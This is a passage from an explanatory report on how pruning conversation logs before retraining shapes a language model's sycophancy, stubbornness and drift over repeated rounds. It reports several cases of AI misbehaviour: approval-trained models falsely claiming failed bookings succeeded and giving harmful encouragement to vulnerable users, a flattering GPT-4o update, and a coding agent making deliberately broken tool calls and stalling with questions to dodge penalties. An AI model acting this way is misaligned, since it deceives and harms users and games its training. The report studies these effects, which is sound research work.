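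| What the operator deletes | Disputes left | Firm overall | Firm when right | Firm when wrong | Right answers after 1,000 new disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 64% | 80% | 40% | 720 |
| Justified concessions | 760 | 84% | 80% | 100% | 480 |
| Stubborn errors | 840 | 57% | 80% | 0% | 880 |
| Cave-ins to false claims | 880 | 73% | 100% | 40% | 840 |
| Every quarrel in which the model held firm | 360 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 400 |

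The last column assumes that a retrained model copies the pattern in its logs exactly, new disputes have the same mix as the old ones, and users who object to a wrong answer supply the right one. A model retrained on the full logs keeps 480 right answers and corrects 240 wrong ones, so it ends with 720 right answers.

Deleting justified concessions and deleting cave-ins, in which the model gave up a right answer, both make the model firmer, but the first leaves it with 240 fewer right answers and the second with 120 more. After an operator deletes the justified concessions, the only concessions left in the logs are cave-ins, so a model that copied the logs exactly would give way only when it was right.

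A model wouldn't copy the logs exactly, because it has to work out from the conversation who is right. If it couldn't tell at all, it would learn only the overall rate of holding firm. With justified concessions deleted, it would hold firm in 84% of all disputes and admit 16% of its errors instead of 60%. Real models probably fall between copying the logs exactly and learning only the overall rate.

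The two rules that improve the outcome require the operator to know who was right. A search for apologies could remove all 360 concessions, while a filter for annoyed users would mostly remove conversations where the model held firm, including many of the 480 where it was right to.

### Training models to resist, to accept, or to do both

The closest experiment is in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024). Two small models debated trivia questions and wrote several alternative replies at each turn, so every debate branched. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. When two alternatives gave different answers, they formed a training pair in which the one with more points was preferred. Some pairs therefore rewarded a model for keeping a right answer, and others for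 abandoning a wrong one.

The researchers trained one version of each model only on pairs that rewarded resistance, another only on pairs that rewarded acceptance, and a third on an equal mix. They then tested the models on new debates. In half, the other side argued against the model's right answer, and in the rest it offered the right answer to a model that was wrong.

| Model | Training | Right after a false argument | Right after a true argument | Overall |
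|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
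| | Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |

Training only to resist made all three models far worse at accepting corrections. The two smaller models got better at defending right answers, but the largest didn't, partly because some of its training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Training only to accept had smaller effects, perhaps because the untrained models already yielded easily.

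The resist-only data resembles the logs of an operator who has deleted every argument the model lost, since all the remaining objections are wrong. The training pairs rewarded the models for defending right answers, and the models then defended wrong ones too. Deletion would probably have a weaker effect, because it only removes examples of giving way, whereas each training pair also penalised a reply that gave way.

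The balanced data seems to have taught the models to compare answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of the balanced 8-billion-parameter model's decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. A model trained on only one kind of argument doesn't need to learn that comparison, because the same response is always correct.

In another of their tests, they answered each of the model's replies with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The untrained 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%. The resist-only model's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but it was just 43.9% before the challenge. An operator who measured only the drop could miss this damage.

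*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to three rounds of persuasion, with appeals to evidence, authority or emotion. When the persuasion was misleading, balanced training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on safety questions from 4.2% to 76.5%. It also made the model more receptive to corrections. Training only to resist persuasion didn't improve both resistance and receptiveness.

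### Side effects of suppressing sycophancy

Methods meant only to reduce sycophancy often have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four open models abandoned a right answer when a user merely disagreed, and how often they corrected a wrong one when given a reference note. They then used preference pairs to train each model, on four sets of questions, not to give in to unsupported disagreement.

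The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the model also became worse at using evidence on at least one of two measures. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 32.9 points less often but also accepted evidence 53.7 points less often. The same model improved on both when the questions were about obscure people and things, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training on both goals at once failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations.

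Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the model components that drive unsupported yielding overlap substantially with those that drive justified updating, so training that weakens one can easily weaken the other. They also found that all four models accepted the same note less often when the user presented it as a personal opinion. An operator's logs contain many such corrections because users seldom cite a source.

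The same trade-off appeared in models fine-tuned to imitate only the preferred replies, which is closer to training on pruned logs. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user who hesitantly suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, while models trained by reinforcement learning to reason about the suggestion accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

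Imitating good examples can also make a model less persistent. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) concerns motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing their behaviour. A good counsellor keeps the client's goal in view without confronting the client. After researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only on replies that did both well, it won 35% of comparisons with the original model on persistence, where 50% would mean no difference. It won 52% on attunement to the client, which was almost no change.

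This closely resembles an operator keeping only successes, and the model still moved towards one of the failures missing from its data. *Rolling With Resistance* attributes the result to good examples not showing which failure to avoid. But adding negative examples didn't reliably fix the problem. Penalising replies that gave in to the client left persistence at 52%, and also penalising confrontation lowered it to 42%.

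Some of these trade-offs may arise because the tested models had little room to reason. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model can't finish reasoning, caving in and correcting itself behave like a single tendency to change its answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has room for a full reply, they become separate tendencies, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Models that reason at length may therefore suffer less from a bad deletion rule than the small models in these experiments.

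*Room to Reconsider* also recommends reporting corrections alongside cave-ins. In the example of the 1,000 disputes, objections turned 120 right answers into wrong ones and 240 wrong answers into right ones. An operator who counted only the cave-ins would conclude that objections make the model less accurate, when they actually produce a net gain of 120 right answers.

### When users' approval decides what stays

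Deleting conversations with dissatisfied users selects for approval. The deletion rule acts as a reward, so it should have some of the same effects as rewarding the model for pleasing people.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it had rewarded for winning approval. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

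OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

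OpenAI's testing before release did not catch the problem. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and it generally scored well on standard tests. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. An operator who prunes conversations by user satisfaction and then judges the retrained model the same way would be prone to the same mistake.

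Several things changed in that update, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested approval alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce replies that earned a thumbs-up and avoid ones that earned a thumbs-down. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence. When a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, much like the customer-service agents who were thanked for work they hadn't done.

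The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning those users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely show in an average, because giving in to every vulnerable user would raise the overall rate by at most two percentage points. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

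The simulated users were cruder than real ones, and many of their descriptions included hints that the person was gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even without these hints. They argue that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies.

They also tried a form of pruning, in which GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations before each round of training and removed those where the model had behaved harmfully. They tested four versions, including one that kept the rejected conversations as negative examples. Pruning often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

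In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model learned to behave harmfully from borderline examples that passed. The filter limited which replies could earn approval, but the model was still rewarded for earning it. An operator who deletes obvious flattery but otherwise keeps whatever pleases users could likewise end up with a model that flatters more subtly.

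### Where models learn to yield

How much pruning matters also depends on the stage of training at which a model learned to give way. Many researchers blame preference training, reasoning that people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Several studies from October and November 2026 challenge that explanation by testing models after successive stages of training. These stages are usually pretraining on general text, which produces a base model, then supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

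*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three sycophancy tests to three model families whose developers had released a version from each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, every model showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The table gives results for the test closest to a factual dispute, which measures how often a model abandons a right answer when a user argues against it.

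| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The fine-tuning data contained 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data, and the four most sycophantic datasets for each model were fine-tuning datasets. But leading commercial models, which had already been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sycophancy could therefore have come from that preference training and spread through imitation.

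*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a model yields depends on what the user does. When the user includes an opinion with the question, even base models shift towards it. When the user objects after the model has answered, without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly keep their answers, while later versions give way more often. This tendency to give way to objections appeared as early as supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family.

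The two studies disagree about base models partly because they applied different kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations, while Yao and colleagues got their clearest result by objecting to multiple-choice answers without giving a reason.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a much larger survey, covered 741 model versions from 30 lines of development. To make the versions comparable, the researchers supplied each model's first answer, usually a moral verdict, and then had a user disagree. Most models already gave way before fine-tuning. The chance of switching typically changed by 11 percentage points between the base model and the released one, rising for some models and falling for others. In OLMo 3 7B, the main increase came late in pretraining, soon after the developers added text containing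 instructions and responses.

Human preferences also look less sycophantic than the usual explanation suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people in three large datasets preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and that agreement was often warranted. But real users voting on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, while annotators in the dataset with the smallest overall margin slightly preferred disagreement with such claims. Real users' approval may therefore be a riskier basis for pruning than paid annotators' judgments.

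Automated judges can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Across 20 values chosen as likely to cause trouble, training a small model to satisfy such criteria produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than training it on opposite criteria. An operator who asks a model to delete "unsupportive" conversations could create the same incentive.

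### How far pruning could shift a model

If these studies are right, pruning may change sycophancy less than it does in the example of the 1,000 disputes. The model in that example learns how to handle objections only from its logs, whereas a real model has already learned much of this from other data. Some sycophancy also depends on what is in the model's context. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any retraining.

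The findings are less reassuring for an operator who uses its logs for supervised fine-tuning, because that is the stage at which the models studied by Yao and colleagues began to give way to bare objections. Later training can also change a tendency that began early. In the persuasion experiments, deliberately one-sided data shifted finished models by tens of percentage points. The effect of pruning probably depends on how one-sided the remaining disputes are and how much of the training data they make up.

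Pruning could also make a model more stubborn by raising its confidence. Yao and colleagues measure how firmly a model holds an answer by its lead over the answer the user suggests:

lead = log p(model's answer) − log p(user's answer)

A model's lead is the natural log of the ratio between the probability it gives its own answer and the probability it gives the user's. The model adopts the user's answer only if the user's message lowers this lead to zero or below. Suppose a message lowers the lead by 2. A model that gives its own answer a 90% probability and the user's 5% has a lead of about 2.9, so it keeps its answer. If the probabilities are 60% and 30%, the lead is about 0.7, and the same message changes its answer. A larger lead makes both right and wrong answers harder to change, so a drop in yielding may mean only that the model has become more confident.

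Confidence protects a model less against suggestions made after it has answered. When a user replied by naming a different answer, most of the released models gave up answers they were confident in nearly as often as answers they were unsure of. An overconfident model could therefore resist a wrong suggestion included in the question but accept the same suggestion in the user's reply.

The average can also stay the same while the model starts yielding on different questions. Huang and Cai found that a released model's own fine-tuning and preference training mostly determine which questions it yields on. One of their test cases describes someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When a user disagreed, the chance that the model Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own assistant, built from the same base model, the chance rose only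 from 49% to 60%. An operator checking for harm from pruning would need to compare results on the same questions before and after retraining.

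## Whether a model's views harden over repeated training rounds

An operator that retrains a model every few weeks, or every few hours, applies its deletion rule each time to conversations shaped by earlier rounds of training. A small bias could therefore grow until the model's view is entrenched. The arithmetic is simple, and researchers have proved theorems about it. But the clearest experiments used image generators, and the evidence from language models is mixed.

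### Two programming languages over ten rounds

Suppose a chatbot recommends two equally good programming languages, A and B, half the time each. Fans of A argue harder, so users talk the chatbot out of its recommendation in 5% of the conversations where it recommends A and 20% of those where it recommends B. The operator deletes every conversation in which the chatbot is talked out of its recommendation, so the probability that a conversation is kept is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B.

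By the formula for selection, the odds in favour of A after one round are 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19 to 1. The retrained chatbot then produces the next set of logs, the operator prunes them by the same rule, and the odds rise by another factor of 1.19. After t rounds, the probability of each reply is proportional to

p₀(y | x) × s(x, y)^t

Here p₀ is the original model's probability and s is the keep-probability. After ten rounds the odds are about 5.6 to 1, so the chatbot recommends A 85% of the time.

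The result changes if half of each round's training data is fresh and evenly split between the languages.

| Rounds of retraining | Share recommending A, trained only on kept replies | Share recommending A, with half fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 52% |
| 5 | 70% | 54% |
| 10 | 85% | 54% |
| 20 | 97% | 54% |

With half fresh data, A's share of the chatbot's replies settles at about 54%. At that point, pruning raises A's share of the kept replies to 58%, and the fresh data brings the average back to 54%. With less fresh data, the share would settle higher, at 77% if a tenth of the data were fresh and 97% if a hundredth were.

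The fresh data must also come from a source that hasn't drifted. If the operator used unpruned conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, those conversations would already favour A, and the share would reach 70% after ten rounds and keep rising. Unpruned logs from the original version would work, which is another reason to archive them.

These figures apply only if the model copies its training data exactly, users go on arguing in the same way, and the keep-probabilities never change. A real model also learns from other data, so its views would probably move more slowly.

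The number of rounds matters as much as the size of the bias. If the operator deleted 1% of the replies recommending B and none of those recommending A, the odds of the model recommending A over B would double after 69 rounds. Doubling would take about 17 years for a chatbot retrained every three months, but two weeks at Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours.

### Pruning as preference training

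Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a similar process in image generators. Services such as Midjourney show a user four images, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images can end up in the training data of later models. In the mathematical version, a user sees K images and picks image x with probability

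e^r(x) ÷ (the sum of e^r over all K images)

where r(x) is the reward, a number for how much the user likes the image. The next model trains on the images that users picked.

As K grows without limit, each round multiplies an image's probability by e^r, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which is the compounding formula with s = e^r. When users choose from only a few images, the change is smaller, because no image can become more than K times as likely in one round. Deleting conversations independently follows the formula exactly, so pruning corresponds to the case of unlimited K.

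Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round until it reaches its maximum, and that its variance shrinks to zero. For pruning, the reason takes one line of algebra:

new average of s = old average of s + (variance of s ÷ old average of s)

A variance can't be negative, so the average chance of a reply being kept never falls. It stops rising only when all the remaining replies are equally likely to be kept. In the example, it starts at 87.5%, reaches 88.1% after one round and 92.7% after ten, and approaches 95%. Over ten rounds, the operator would see its deletions fall from 12.5% of conversations to 7.3%. This would happen only because the chatbot's advice had become more one-sided, but it would look like progress.

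The same paper connects this process to preference training. Developers commonly train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. They maximise the average reward minus β times the distance between the new and old distributions of replies, and the solution is proportional to

p₀(x) × e^(r(x) ÷ β)

Retraining for t rounds on curated output gives p₀(x) × e^(t × r(x)), the same result as preference training with a penalty of β = 1/t. Ten rounds of pruning are therefore equivalent to a penalty of 0.1. Developers choose the penalty in ordinary preference training, but repeated pruning lowers it every round without anyone deciding to.

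### Alignment or loss of variety

People who favour pruning can cite these theorems in support, because an operator that keeps accurate replies gets a more accurate model without building a separate system to score replies.

Critics can cite the same theorems. In the limit, the model produces only the replies with the highest reward, so any reply the curators liked even slightly less disappears. If option A suits 55% of programmers and option B suits the other 45%, a chatbot that always recommends A gives that 45% the wrong advice.

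Much of this disagreement is about which questions the deletion rule affects. Whether 1900 was a leap year has one right answer, and a model that always gives it has lost nothing of value. On matters of taste, or questions that experts haven't settled, the same process removes reasonable answers. A rule that deletes whatever is embarrassing doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of question.

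Deleting data based on one trait can also reduce variety in others. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated curator kept 2,500. When the curator favoured airplanes, the generator ended up making almost nothing else. When it favoured images of any class that a classifier could identify confidently, the classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. An operator that kept only confident-sounding replies could similarly change which subjects or opinions dominate its data.

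Real images prevented most of this. When they made up two-thirds of each round's training data, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model trained on this kind of mixture stays within a fixed distance of the real data, but the guarantee holds only if the curated share is below 1/K, where K is the number of images users choose among. With four images, the curated share must be less than a quarter of the training data.

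### When users' tastes change too

The theorems assume that curators' preferences stay the same, but people who use a model every day may come to like what it produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this effect to the mathematics in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, where users' preferences move a fraction of the way towards the new model's average output after each round.

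If the model trains only on what users picked, the system has one possible end state for each kind of output, in which the model produces only that kind and users prefer it. Wei and colleagues prove that a kind of output with a large enough head start, in both the model's output and users' preferences, will eventually be the only one left, which they call "winner lock-in". Which kind wins depends on where the system started, so it may not be the one users would have chosen at the beginning.

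In the CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users who initially preferred only airplanes drove the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and those who initially preferred only cats drove the generator towards cats. Because these preferences began as exclusive and moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, fixed preferences would have had much the same effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about changing tastes.

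When real images made up 90% of the training data, the classes stayed close to equal whichever one users had preferred at first. Wei and colleagues also tried using fewer real images but choosing them to favour four classes that were likely to shrink. When these images made up a third of the training data, each of the four classes still had at least 8.4% of the output after 20 rounds. When the real images were split equally among all the classes, the same four had 5.9% to 7.7%, even with real images making up half the data. An operator that knows which replies its rule removes most often could weight its fresh data towards them in the same way.

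### When models learn from one another

Models also train on other models' output, as GPT-6 Astra probably did. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) examines two models that do this while different people curate each model's output. It proves that the pair settles into a stable state if both train on enough real data. But more curation doesn't always bring a model closer to what its own curators want.

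Zhang and colleagues experimented with two image generators, one whose curators preferred warm colours and one whose curators preferred cool colours. Raising the curated share of the first generator's training data from 50% to 60% improved its score for warm colours when at most 30% of its generated data came from the other model. In a setting where the other model supplied more, the same change lowered the score because much of the additional data reflected the preference for cool colours.

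Their test on language models produced no such reversal. They trained two copies of the small Qwen2.5-0.5B, one to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, and gave each only data from the other's task. Each copy got better at handling the other's kind of text, but its score on its own task barely changed. The evidence that curation can backfire is therefore stronger for image generators than for chatbots.

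### Beliefs that pass between users and models

Chatbots can influence what people believe, and developers then train new models on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop could entrench false beliefs across a whole population.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their opinions, so they count those opinions twice. They pass their strengthened beliefs back to the AI, and the double counting continues.

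Whether this leads the group astray depends on the amount of trust. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the AI system's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI system. Trust of 1 means treating someone else's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of the weight. The group fails to converge on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 in both directions are enough for lock-in. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually converges on the truth. The condition for lock-in looks easy to meet with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Fact-checking, and anything a model learns independently of its users, would also make lock-in less likely.

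Qiu and colleagues illustrated the idea with 100 simulated people, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people took their starting opinions from a Reddit debate forum, on four topics that included falling populations and American campaign finance. In each round they consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, which summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and didn't retrain any model, so the result came from language models revising their opinions within a conversation.

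They also analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations with 167,062 real users over about a year, measuring the variety of concepts in the users' messages, with a focus on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new version of GPT, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three version changes they could test.

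Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences. In this analysis, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not (p = 0.07). They call the findings early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The study measured what users wrote about, so it can't show that the models' own views hardened.

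Pruning could plausibly make the feedback loop worse, though Qiu and colleagues did not examine it. In their model, the group's beliefs move back towards the truth because people make their own measurements. A user who wins an argument with a chatbot often does so because they had information the chatbot lacked, so an operator that deletes those arguments removes some of the most independent evidence in its logs.

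### The hot-stove effect

In the example of the two languages, A gained ground because of a lasting difference in how users argued. A view can also harden because of bad luck early on. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Someone who gets an unlucky result from an option and never tries it again will go on underrating it, whereas someone who overrates an option keeps trying it and discovers the mistake.

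A learner can come to underestimate an option without giving it up completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option is worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they don't. If the first two results average 1, the ten further results are expected to bring the learner's overall average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, the single further result is expected to raise it only to −2/3. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% of them are negative. The bias fades if all the learners keep sampling for long enough.

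A chatbot could develop the same bias. If several early users happen to reject language B and the operator deletes those conversations, the next version recommends B less often. It then has fewer conversations that could show B is a good choice. Pruning also makes it harder to correct an overrated option. A chatbot that overrates A keeps recommending it and would normally learn from its mistakes, but the operator deletes the conversations in which users show that A was a poor choice.

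Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, measured how often an early rejection becomes permanent in an AI system that improves software. The system used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite the code around a second model that answers questions about videos. It tested each new version on a fixed set of questions and compared the score with that of the best version so far. Lin and colleagues calculate the chance that the system permanently abandons a useful idea as

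Φ((ω − Δ) ÷ σ) × (1 − ρ)

Δ is the idea's true advantage and σ is the amount of random noise in the comparison. Because the system selected the best version so far for its high score, part of that score is luck, and ω is the size of that part. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets, which here is the chance that the idea loses its first test. ρ is the chance that the system reconsiders an idea after rejecting it.

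One useful idea was to let the second model see more frames of each video. Lin and colleagues estimated its true advantage at 0.65 percentage points, the noise at 1.65 points, the lucky part of the score it had to beat at 1.01 points, and the chance that a rejected idea would be reconsidered at 7.6%. On these estimates, the idea had a 58.5% chance of losing its first test and a 54% chance of being rejected and never reconsidered. Of 12 runs, 6 never adopted it. Those 6 answered 64.9% of new questions correctly, compared with 67.6% for the others. In one of the runs that never adopted the idea, the system wrote in its notes that it was "MINED OUT" after a single bad result.

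By the same formula, reconsidering half of all rejected ideas would lower the chance of losing this one from 54% to 29%, while testing on four times as many questions would lower it only to 40%. A chatbot's developers could do something similar to reconsidering by keeping some training examples of an unpopular recommendation, regardless of how early users reacted. The comparison is loose, because Lin and colleagues changed software rather than the models' weights. Their system also dropped an idea after one test, whereas a chatbot trained on pruned logs would usually keep recommending B some of the time.

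### What happens in language models

Language models lose variety when they train on their own output. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) had models generate logical expressions, which a program can check for correctness. Over repeated rounds, the expressions stayed correct but became less varied, and how much variety they lost depended on the share of generated data. Fresh data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The theorems about real data are more encouraging, but they apply to models that can learn any distribution perfectly.

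The changes aren't always steady. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that repeated self-training strengthens whatever bias a model started with, provided the model learns from examples roughly as probability theory prescribes. When the researchers fine-tuned models on natural language, some features changed less predictably. Compositionality, which means building complex meanings from simpler parts, did not move in one direction throughout.

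A model that rewards itself could entrench a view with no users involved. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a method that rewards each reply by the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Under the preference-training formula with a penalty of 1, each round would square the probabilities and rescale them. A model that recommended language A 60% of the time would do so 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually right, but the method strengthens a wrong answer just as quickly if that is the most likely one.

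An operator that asks a model to choose which of its own conversations to keep could get a milder version of this. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that six language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, tended to overrate their own output. The tendency grew as the models repeatedly criticised and revised their work, even though their weights didn't change. Larger model size and accurate outside feedback reduced it. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that using one model as both writer and judge may amplify its biases.

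There is also evidence against compounding. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) concludes that repeating finetuning mostly has no further effect. In Kongsilp's nightly training, several models lost most of what they had learned within two months, so lessons can fade as well as accumulate. When Sumit and colleagues repeatedly kept a model's most confident answers, its overconfidence reached only about five percentage points after five rounds.

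None of these studies pruned a language model's replies according to the opinions they expressed and then retrained it for many rounds. Until someone does, an operator can check for hardening by comparing each new version's answers on matters of taste with those of both the previous version and the original model, because the change in a single round may be too small to notice. With 1,000 answers from each version, the first round's change from 50% to 54% would be hard to tell from chance, but the change to 70% after five rounds would be obvious.

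## Whether deleting misbehaviour removes it from the model

Deleting examples of a model's misbehaviour can make the next version misbehave more, contrary to what the operator expects. When the company Cursor discarded one kind of failure by its coding agent, Composer, the agent produced more failures of that kind.

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle in which they train Composer, a coding agent. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from programmers' sessions with the current version. They turn users' reactions into rewards and check each new version for regressions before releasing it. In a comparison among live users, this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

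Composer works by making tool calls, which are requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt never earned a negative reward. The researchers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

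### Why a discarded attempt can pay

Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns −1, and a discarded attempt counts as 0. If the agent has a probability p of succeeding, its expected reward for trying is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is below zero whenever p is less than 0.5, so on those tasks a broken call does better than a real attempt.

| Chance of success | Expected reward for trying | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if penalised |
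|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

If a broken call is penalised as much as a failure, trying is better on any task the agent has some chance of completing. These rewards are only illustrative. Many training methods subtract an average reward over many tasks. Under those methods, having an attempt discarded is better for the agent than trying whenever the expected reward for trying is below that average.

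Broken calls became more common because of the attempts that Cursor kept. Each penalised failure makes a real attempt at that kind of task less likely, so other responses, including broken calls, become more likely. A discarded attempt doesn't change the weights, so the increase didn't come from rewarding broken calls.

The effect of deletion depends on how the operator treats the failures that remain. If the operator trains a model only to imitate the remaining logs, training favours the replies in those logs over the deleted ones. If the operator also penalises the remaining failures, training discourages a penalised reply more than a deleted one. Suppose a chatbot's operator penalises lost arguments but deletes any conversation in which the chatbot insulted the user. In a dispute that the chatbot would probably lose, an insult avoids the penalty. The chatbot would have to produce a few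 insults by chance before training could favour them, but it would then learn to use them in disputes it was losing.

Composer learned a second way to avoid penalties, although nobody had deleted anything. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer clarifying questions. Cursor wanted the agent to ask sometimes, because some requests are ambiguous. But the reward never penalised asking too often, and the agent's editing rate fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

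An operator may not notice the first problem by reading its training data, because the data doesn't include the broken calls. Counting the examples discarded in each round would reveal the problem.

### Screening out exploits or penalising them

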